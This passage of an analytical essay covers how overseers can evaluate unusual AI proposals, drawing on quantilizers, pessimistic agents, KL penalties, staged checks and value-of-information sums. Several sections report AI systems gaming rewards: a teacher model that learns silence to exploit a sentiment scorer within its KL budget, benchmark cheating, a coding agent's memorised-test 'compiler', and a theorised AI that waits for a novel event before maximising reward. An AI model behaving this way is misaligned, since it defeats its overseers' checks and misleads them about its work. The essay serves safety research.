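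Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks with faulty scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned points for leaning forward, and an optimiser learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the optimiser in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, and only with *q* = 0.01. In a pinball game, the one task where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did slightly worse than imitation. That result doesn't contradict the proof, because the learned versions only approximated a true quantilizer, but the experiments give only weak support for using the method in practice.

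### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead propose an agent that keeps a list of possible worlds and updates the probability of each as it learns. The agent selects worlds, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, *β*. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those worlds.

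Suppose a familiar action earns 0.5 in every world. A new action earns 0.9 in world A (70% probability), 0.1 in world B (26%) and 0 in world C (4%). The new action earns about 0.66 on average, so an ordinary agent would take it. An agent with *β* = 0.95 considers worlds A and B, and keeps to the familiar action because the new one earns only 0.1 in world B. With *β* = 0.6, it would consider only world A and take the new action.

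Such an agent would explore very little, so it can defer to a mentor (a person or a known-safe program) that acts on its behalf. It defers when every plan has a worst-case estimate of zero. It may also defer when, under a plausible guess about the mentor and the world, the mentor would do better than the agent's own worst-case estimate.

The central theorem concerns an event *E* that has never happened. With a probability of at least

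1 − (1 − *β*) / *w*,

the agent never causes *E* for the first time. Either the mentor causes it or it doesn't happen. Here *w* is the probability that the agent initially gives to one particular gloomy world, which is exactly like the real one until *E* occurs and pays nothing ever after.

The proof depends on that gloomy world. Until *E* happens, the gloomy world and the real one make the same predictions, so no evidence can count against the gloomy one alone. If *β* is high enough, the agent keeps the gloomy world among those it considers and expects to get no reward after causing *E*. It therefore prefers any plan with a better worst case, and defers to the mentor if there is none.

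This guarantee is only useful if the agent is extremely pessimistic. If *w* is one in a million, keeping the chance of a violation below 1% requires a *β* of 99.999999%. If the agent first watches the mentor for a while, it can come to assign a higher probability to the true model of the world, which reduces the pessimism needed.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The real world is on the agent's list.
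- So is the gloomy version of it, which means that a program within the agent's limits could recognise *E*.
- The true rewards never fall to zero.

The overseer must also trust the mentor not to cause a disaster before concluding that it won't happen. But nobody has to describe the disaster or even be able to recognise it at the time. This gives an overseer worried about unlisted harms much stronger assurance than a set of safety limits can.

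The agent treats good events that have never happened the same way as bad ones, unless the mentor causes them first, because a world in which all reward ends after the first use of a new vaccine is no harder to describe than one in which it ends after an explosion. The agent isn't completely paralysed, because *w* is smaller for events that take longer to describe, and at a given *β* the guarantee doesn't cover sufficiently complicated ones, including disasters.

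Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it defers falls towards zero. It can also surpass the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5, the agent learns to favour the first. Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains too, because people often miss patterns that their experience supports with 99% confidence, but they argue for this only informally. They also give no limit on how long the agent takes to catch up, and no computer could run the agent unless its list of worlds were very simple.

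*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why some outside help is necessary. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. An agent with no further information can only guess which is which. The paper's agent asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations and assumes that similar situations call for similar actions. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor approaches zero over time, and that the agent asks for help less and less often.

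Their proof gives a limit on how fast this happens, but progress is slow when situations differ in many ways. The limit on the average shortfall after *T* steps shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. A million steps reduce the limit about 32-fold with one feature but only about halve it with ten.

### Staying close to an imitator

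Both proposals sound similar to something developers already do. When they train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often penalise it for moving away from a base model that has learned to imitate human writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may fail to exclude bad actions in new situations.

The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, which is the average of ln(model's probability ÷ base's probability) over all the actions the model might take, weighted by how likely the model is to take each one. Suppose people would never take some action, but an imitator trained on limited data can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. A model that always takes the action is infinitely far from the people but only ln 10,000, or about 9.2 units, from the imitator. The penalty is based on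 the distance from the imitator, although the distance from the people is what matters.

The problem is worst for behaviour that is easy to describe. An ideal imitator considers many theories of how people behave and gives more weight to simpler ones. One such theory is that people act normally until some event *E*, then do whatever earns the most reward. Until *E* happens, this theory predicts exactly what the ordinary theory does, so past data can't count against it. If it takes 20 extra bits to describe, it keeps about a millionth of the ordinary theory's weight. An AI could therefore wait for *E* and then switch to maximising its reward, while staying within a total distance of only about 14 units from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove that more training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

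This argument resembles the gloomy-world argument in the 2020 paper, where an unrefuted theory about life after *E* makes the agent cautious. In the 2024 paper, the unrefuted theory is about what people would do after *E*, and it has the opposite effect of permitting the agent to act.

Cohen and colleagues tried a mild version with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An AI played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its behavior could differ from Mixtral's by at most 10 or 20 units over the whole conversation. The AI learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing too. The sentiment program scored each of the student's silences as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The AI's first silences were unlikely under Mixtral and used up part of the limit, but later ones used almost none because Mixtral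 predicted more silence after the first few.

A distance of 10 units corresponds to behaviour with a base probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student in this way. Another language model judged the original Mixtral to be the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-unit AI and 85% with the 10-unit one.

The experiment shows that an AI can exploit an imitator's uncertainty, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. Mixtral is not an ideal imitator, the harm was trivial, and staying silent was a simple habit that happened to earn reward, whereas the theory concerns simple rules for maximising reward. Still, a quantilizer has the same weakness if its base distribution comes from an imitator, because its harm is only limited to 1/*q* times that of the imitator, which may sometimes do things no trusted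 person would.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory of the person gives it. If three theories put an action at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then usually add up to less than 1, and the AI asks for help with a probability equal to the shortfall. As long as the true theory is among the plausible ones, an AI that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. In 2024 nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator. They accept that using one would hold back a very capable AI, and offer "a roadmap to non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

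### Doubting the score

Recent work mostly keeps the pessimism and applies it to the score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, studied *best-of-N* sampling, in which a language model writes *N* answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. This makes any given answer at most *N* times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so it resembles a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*N*. As *N* grows, the chosen answer is more often an odd one that the reward model overrates.

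They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. It predicts poorly for unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward model's score. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers when a small model wrote 512 answers to each problem.

| Method of choosing | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
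|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

In two of the three tests, the best method was to ignore the score and choose the most typical answer, which is striking evidence for distrusting strange answers when the score is a poor guide. But these problems have known solutions, and a typical answer is often right, so the tests can't show how many real discoveries a penalty on unusual answers would throw away. An earlier method kept the chosen answers as a whole close to the base distribution, and Yu and colleagues themselves criticise it for blocking better answers that were only slightly unusual.

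*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model retrained to give low scores where its predictions are uncertain. In the paper's tests, an AI trained on these scores did better without a penalty for departing from the base model's behaviour than with one. This suggests that overconfident scores create some of the need to keep an AI close to familiar behaviour.

A guardrail can also filter actions by how likely they are to cause harm, regardless of how rare they are. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes one that estimates an action's chance of harm under each plausible theory of the world and blocks the action if the highest estimate is too high. In simulations, a guardrail that considered many theories was extremely conservative, while one that considered few usually underestimated how dangerous the harmful actions were. An overseer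 would still have to choose how many theories the guardrail should consider.

### The case for and against refusal by default

An overseer could take the same approach without this mathematics by refusing any unprecedented action unless someone shows that it is safe. The best argument for this is that gains are usually limited, while losses may not be. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can abstain and earn 0, or act and earn at most 1 but risk a loss of any size. As the possible loss grows, the probability of success required for approval approaches 100%. They prove that an agent that always acts at the first opportunity, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss.

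Their model assumes that abstaining is always safe, but their motivating examples include self-driving cars and surgical robots, which can do serious harm by stopping halfway. A doctor who refuses to prescribe an untested drug also leaves the patient with the disease. Where possible, designers should build a safe fallback first, as Google did by letting its cooling plants return to their ordinary controllers. Where no safe fallback is possible, the overseer has to compare the strange action with the best alternative, as with move 37.

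Familiar actions can also be harmful. A base distribution drawn from the refrigerator designs of 1960 would have favoured chlorofluorocarbons and made a safer substitute look suspicious. None of the guarantees would have helped, because they only limit how much worse the agent can do than people already do. Cohen and colleagues answer that the trusted people need only avoid the particular outcomes the overseer fears. That works for sudden disasters that people know how to avoid, but not for slow harm that nobody has noticed.

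Rarity is also a poor measure of danger. A random 12-character password is safe, even though its probability is less than 1 in 10²³. The agent that wiped out a company's old sales records did so with a routine edit. A quantilizer handles the password sensibly, because its limit also applies to groups of actions and choosing some random password is common, but the quantilizer could still make the edit that wiped out the records.

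Rarity also doesn't show how hard an action is to check. A quantilizer based on human proofs would almost never have produced the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, yet proof checkers could verify it. Defenders can reasonably say these methods are meant for harms nobody can specify or test for. But if a reliable check exists, the overseer can use it and let the AI search freely.

Refusal also has a drawback that grows with time, because an agent that abstains learns nothing about what it refused. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is far from anything familiar, no agent can learn safely which actions are good, and the best it can do is abstain forever. The agent could ask a mentor instead, but each unusual case then takes up a person's time, and frequent requests can lead to approval fatigue. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor chooses an action instead of approving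 one, so a tired mentor can't just click "yes". But the mentor has to know what to do, and in a truly new situation may know no more than the agent.

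## What the cases share, where they differ, and the rules they support

The table compares the proposals AIs made in the earlier cases. It leaves out MONA and quantilizers because they are ways to restrict an AI's actions, not proposals.

| Case | What was novel | Was it sound? | What decided it | Cost of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | A shoulder hit that experts took for a mistake | Yes | AlphaGo's record beforehand, stronger programs afterwards | At worst, a lost game |
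| Sakana's GPU programs | Speedups of 10 to 100 times | Many were not | Outsiders ran the programs again | Slow or faulty software |
| Answers to Erdős's problems | Solutions where the website listed none | 13 of 200 | Mathematicians who knew what the questions meant | False claims of discovery |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines that nobody had read | Yes | Several proof checkers, and people who read the statement | A false theorem underneath later work |
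| ST5 antenna | A bent wire that no engineer would have drawn | Yes | Measurements outside the simulator | Satellites with a poor radio link |
| Evolved oscillators | Circuits without the usual timing parts | Some only picked up radio waves | An oscilloscope | Parts that fail outside the laboratory |
| Google's cooling settings | Colder water, and load spread over more machines | Apparently | Meters in working plants | Wasted electricity, or damaged servers if the limits were wrong |
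| AI research ideas | Methods that experts rated above people's | Apparently no better than people's | 43 small projects | About $2,700 per project |
| Software agents' irreversible steps | Usually little | Some were | Replays with and without a correction | Money or records that nobody can recover |

In most of these cases, the deciding evidence came from outside the score the AI was working towards. Go and formal proof are exceptions, because winning a game and satisfying a proof checker are so close to what people wanted. How strange a solution looked was a poor guide to whether it was good. The antenna and the oscillators came from similar search methods and looked equally odd to engineers, while the GPU program that filled in a constant contained pages of ordinary-looking code.

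The table gives some evidence of which checks work, but it can't show how often strange proposals are sound, because people tend to write about the dramatic ones.

### Four differences between the cases

In Go and formal proof the specification is exact, so the overseer only has to check whether the action satisfies it. The antenna's written requirements were nearly as good until NASA changed the orbit. Nobody has an exact specification for a good research idea, so the experts' first scores partly measured how promising each proposal sounded.

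The weaker the specification, the more the overseer needs a check the AI did not optimise against. Engineers could time a GPU program with a different script or measure an antenna in a chamber. Readers of research proposals had no such check until somebody did the proposed research. If an agent proposes an irreversible step, taking it may be the only full check. MONA can help keep an AI from weakening a later check.

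People who can undo an action need less evidence before trying it. Google's operators could reverse most settings within minutes, so they could try a setting and learn from the meters whether it worked. Nobody can repair an antenna in orbit or take back an email that a customer has read, so those decisions need more evidence beforehand.

When a person has to build on the AI's action, the overseer also needs an explanation to work from, even if other evidence has already shown that the action is sound. People can send data through an antenna without understanding it, but a person who took over from AlphaGo after Move 37 might have wasted the move. Similarly, a researcher who adopts an AI's idea has to work out the details and notice when it is failing.

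No case in the table combines a vague specification, the lack of an independent check, permanent harm and a person who must carry on. A proposal to release a new organism into the wild could combine all four, so advice about such proposals rests more on argument than on experience.

### The checks in order

An overseer should usually begin with checks that don't expose anyone to the action, and can stop as soon as one of them settles the question. For example, a theorem doesn't need a trial if its proof has passed several proof checkers and people have read its statement.

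| Step | Reason to stop | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the specification | It leaves out something people care about | Several cases |
| 2. Compare the gain with what is possible and usual | The gain is impossible, or far above normal for no known reason | One case, GPU programs |
| 3. Run held-out tests and vary the conditions | The advantage disappears | Several cases |
| 4. Seek an explanation that people can check without trusting the AI | A step in it is false | Several cases, mostly proofs and short programs |
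| 5. Run a bounded trial, if people can contain the harm | The trial does harm or brings no measurable benefit | Several cases, but mostly cooling plants |
| 6. Otherwise refuse, and say what evidence would reopen the question | | Argument alone |

The order itself also rests on argument alone.

A fault in the specification can make every later test misleading, and such faults are common. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five sets of tests for AI agents that use the command line. Given only the task description, leading models could cheat on 323 of the tasks, or 16%. An overseer can have an AI attack a specification in this way before anyone relies on it. Zhong and colleagues propose alternating such attacks with repairs.

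Experts don't always agree on what counts as a fault. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, filtered out 43 KernelBench tasks, some because their answer was a constant. The Scaling Intelligence Lab kept some of the odd tasks METR had flagged, because they resemble real work. Outsiders can also notice things the original team missed. Feng and colleagues' count of apparently new Erdős solutions fell from nine to five as they checked the literature and consulted more experts, although nobody had found an error in the mathematics.

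The second step works best where physics sets a limit. For example, at a data centre with a power usage effectiveness of 1.12, no change to the cooling can cut the electricity bill by more than about 11% (0.12/1.12). For GPU programs, the Scaling Intelligence Lab says that even a result at the limit deserves a closer look, because the limit assumes perfect use of the chip. In the many fields without such a limit, the overseer can only compare a claim with past improvements.

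Held-out tests should add no new requirements but should test the existing ones in a different way. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden test might join them, group the rows and filter the groups.

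Every model came close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For tasks that take under 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points. For tasks over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, because a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, though some of it probably comes from honest work that falls short. Either way, an overseer needs more hidden tests for a larger proposal.

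When the overseer asks for an explanation, agreement among reviewers is a weak substitute for testing it. In one part of their study, Canale and Soulis had 13 AI models diagnose failed runs, and scored the diagnoses both by agreement with other models and by how much the resulting corrections helped. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on agreement, picking the step that most other models blamed in 87% of runs, but eighth on how much its corrections helped. The differences between models were too small to give a reliable ranking, but across all 13 the two scores matched only loosely. If an explanation says that one part of a design produces the gain, the overseer can remove that part and see whether the gain goes away.

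A bounded trial needs a comparison too. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step and let the agent repeat its own action, 27.7% of the new attempts succeeded anyway, so a useless correction would have seemed to work more than a quarter of the time. Luo's team dealt with the same problem by alternating the AI and the old controller from day to day.

### Refusing with conditions

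Health services often have to decide about a treatment before there is good evidence. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) gives them seven questions to answer in order. The questions cover whether the treatment is likely to be worth its price, whether approval commits money that can't be recovered, and whether more research is worthwhile and possible. The answers lead to one of four verdicts: approve, approve while research continues, allow only within research, or reject.

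When overseers allow an action "only within research", they refuse general use but specify what would change their decision. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* applies the questions to an irreversible keyhole repair of the body's main artery. No randomised trial existed. Few patients need the operation, so removing all uncertainty would have been worth only about £11 million in the UK, too little to justify a long, expensive trial. But most of the uncertainty was about how many patients die from the operation, which a short study could measure. The paper concludes that surgeons should offer the repair only within research.

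An overseer can refuse an AI's proposal in the same way, by naming the most important uncertainty and the smallest study that would reduce it. For example, the overseer could say, "We would look again if a second copy, built from different parts, kept its frequency within 1%." Rejecting the proposal only as "too strange" would not show anyone what evidence could change the decision.

Claxton and colleagues also describe a case where approval can come before some of the evidence. Some evidence, such as the rate of a rare side effect, may appear only once a treatment is in wide use. It can then make sense to approve a treatment that looks slightly worse than the alternative, if the knowledge gained is worth more than the expected loss. It would be dangerous to apply this argument to an action that could do catastrophic harm.

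### One proposal, six responses

Imagine a proposal that is 60% likely to be sound. It gains 10 if it is sound and loses 100 if it is not. Refusal is worth 0, and outright approval is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34.

The approval threshold is 100/110, or about 91%, so the overseer should not approve the proposal outright.

Now suppose that a bounded trial catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and that full use follows a pass. The trial exposes people to a fraction *e* of the full gain or loss. Full use then brings the whole gain or loss on top. The plan is worth

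*e* × (−34) + (0.6 × 0.9 × 10) − (0.4 × 0.1 × 100) = −34*e* + 5.4 − 4.

| Response | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | | 0 |
| Approve outright | 6 − 40 | −34 |
| Trial at 5% exposure | −1.7 + 5.4 − 4 | −0.3 |
| Trial at 1% exposure, with equally good detection | −0.34 + 5.4 − 4 | about +1.1 |
| Trial at 1% exposure that every bad action passes | −0.34 + 5.4 − 40 | about −35 |
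| New simulation, then a trial at 5% exposure | −0.13 + 4.86 − 0.8 | about +3.9 |

The 5% trial is slightly worse than refusing, because its harm outweighs the value of the information it provides. The trial would be worthwhile at any exposure below about 4.1% (1.4/34). If the action passes, the chance that it is sound is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or 93%, which is only just above the threshold, so the plan is fragile. At 1% exposure, the trial must catch a little over 87% of bad actions to be better than refusal.

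Every bad action could pass the trial if the harm takes years to appear or begins only at full scale. The trial would then be slightly worse than outright approval, since it would still reject some good actions. An overseer who saw a trial go well would also become more confident for no good reason.

The last row adds a simulation that the AI did not help build. Suppose it catches 80% of bad actions, rejects 10% of good ones and takes almost no resources to run. Good actions then reach the trial with probability 0.54 and bad ones with probability 0.08, so the trial's expected loss falls from 1.7 to 0.05 × (8 − 5.4) = 0.13. This reduction is the main argument for running the harmless checks first. The 3.9 figure assumes that the simulation and the trial make mistakes independently. If every bad action that the trial misses also gets past the simulation, the plan is worth only about 0.7.

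Decision analysts call the benefit of learning something before deciding the *value of information*. An overseer who could learn for certain whether this proposal is sound would approve it 60% of the time and gain 10 each time, for an average of 6. Without that knowledge, the best choice is to refuse, which gives 0, so the knowledge is worth 6. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls this the expected value of perfect information, and calls the value of a particular set of data the expected value of sample information. Here the trial's result is worth 1.4, before subtracting the harm the trial does. No explanation, simulation or trial of this proposal can be worth more than 6, and the overseer can use that limit to decide when to stop investigating.

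These sums treat a loss of 100 as ten times as bad as a loss of 10. An overseer who especially fears large losses could instead work out the most they should pay for the answer, a measure that *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces to work by Howard in the 1960s.

Shrinking a trial also tends to make it less informative. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents an economic model in which a regulator tests an AI product on a limited group before deciding on general release. The chance that a test with *μ* users is informative is (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the smallest number of users that guarantees a result and *α* is below 1. If a 5% trial is just large enough to guarantee a result and *α* is one half, a 1% trial would be informative with probability √0.2, or about 45%.

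The 1% trial is still worth about +0.3 if the overseer refuses the action whenever the result is inconclusive, but about −18.5 if the overseer treats an inconclusive result as a pass. So the overseer should decide before the trial what would count as a clear result, and treat anything else as inconclusive.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting can be better than approving now, even when a proposal passes the approval threshold. If a proposal with the same stakes is 95% likely to be sound, approving it now has an expected value of 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. But if a reliable test result will arrive next year and the delay cuts the gain from 10 to 9, an overseer who waits and approves the action only if it is sound can expect 0.95 × 9 = 8.55.

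The difference of about 4 is the extra value of waiting, which environmental economists call quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Clearing is permanent, but a government that waits can still clear the forest later, after learning what it is worth. Clearing it today therefore has to be better than waiting, which is a stricter test than beating permanent preservation.

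*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. In the example, waiting is worth 8.55 more than refusing for ever but only about 4 more than approving now. An overseer who is ready to approve should use the smaller figure as the value of waiting. Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions change when people can develop land a little at a time, and a bounded trial is a choice of that kind.

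Waiting is valuable here because the harm is permanent. If the overseer could stop a bad action when the result arrived, after a loss of only 5, approving now would be worth 9.5 − 0.25 = 9.25, more than waiting. Money that can't be recovered has a similar effect. Claxton and colleagues point out that a hospital can't get back what it spent on long-lived equipment if a treatment later loses its approval, so it may be right to hold back even a treatment that looks worthwhile.

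Delay helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast two earlier economic models of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman's model favours delay because knowledge about the danger arrives with time. Gans's model can favour faster adoption, if adoption is reversible, because people learn by using the technology. An overseer should therefore ask where the missing knowledge will come from, since putting off the decision when nobody plans to run a test amounts to refusal.

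Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where money spent too early may be impossible to recover, but the warming that happens during a delay is also irreversible.

The effect may also be small in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than estimating the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. This is only one study in a different field, but it suggests that an overseer should estimate the gain and the loss carefully before refining any estimate of the value of delay.

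### Where the rules conflict

If the overseer tells the AI's developers what evidence would reopen a refusal, the AI can game that requirement, and the named test soon stops being held out. The overseer can publish the requirement and hide the test cases, as Zhao and colleagues did, and use fresh cases for each attempt. This adds work to every attempt, and there may be only one suitable laboratory or simulator.

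An overseer who is suspicious of large gains will be most suspicious of the most valuable discoveries. The GPU program that skipped the zeros in a diagonal matrix really was about 51 times faster. An overseer should put an extraordinary claim to a better test, and refuse only if no such test exists or the claim fails it.

Demanding an explanation before acting can delay what overseers would learn from a trial. The wait is most worthwhile when a mistake is expensive and no small trial can reveal it, as with a gravitational-wave detector, and least worthwhile when meter readings can show within hours whether the action works, as in a cooling plant.

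If overseers had to follow six steps for every unfamiliar command, they would also soon start approving commands out of fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues describe. For small, reversible actions, a standing limit and an automatic test are usually enough.

### Setting the threshold

People who fear lost discoveries may want a different response from people who fear hidden harm, even if both agree that the invented proposal is 60% likely to be sound.

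Someone worried about lost discoveries may argue that a gain of 10 is too low, because one sound discovery leads to others. If the true gain is 50, the approval threshold falls from 91% to 67%. Outright approval still loses 10 on average, but the 5% trial is now worth −0.5 + 27 − 4 = 22.5, so refusing to run it would be a serious mistake.

Someone who fears hidden harm may argue that the loss could be 1,000. The threshold then rises to 99%, and even the 1% trial is worth about −3.9 + 5.4 − 40 = −38.5. The trial would have to catch more than 99.6% of bad actions to beat refusal, and hardly any trial can be shown to do that. This person would spend the money on simulations and independent checks, and would see more merit in quantilizers and pessimistic agents, which need no list of possible harms.

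A lenient threshold made sense in Go and in cooling plants with good limits, because the possible loss was small and strange actions brought gains. The cautious position fits actions whose harm could spread or last, such as releasing an insect that can breed. Problems arise when overseers apply the threshold suited to one kind of case to the other.

The person who proposes an action may not be the best one to choose the numbers. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic about harm than the rest of society. In their model, a regulator who can't see what developers believe does best by first choosing between release and a limited test and, after a test, choosing between release and withdrawal. The model describes a simplified economy, but the same worry applies inside a company, where a team that has worked on a proposal for months will tend to underrate its dangers.

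Some of the disagreement is about measurable facts. In the invented example, the value of the 1% trial depends mostly on how many bad actions it catches. An overseer could test this by putting some proposals that experts already know to be bad through the trial, in a copy of the system where they can do no damage, just as Mitchell and colleagues would plant known errors among an agent's requests. The test would measure how well the trial detects known harms, which would otherwise be a guess, but it would not cover harms that nobody has thought of.
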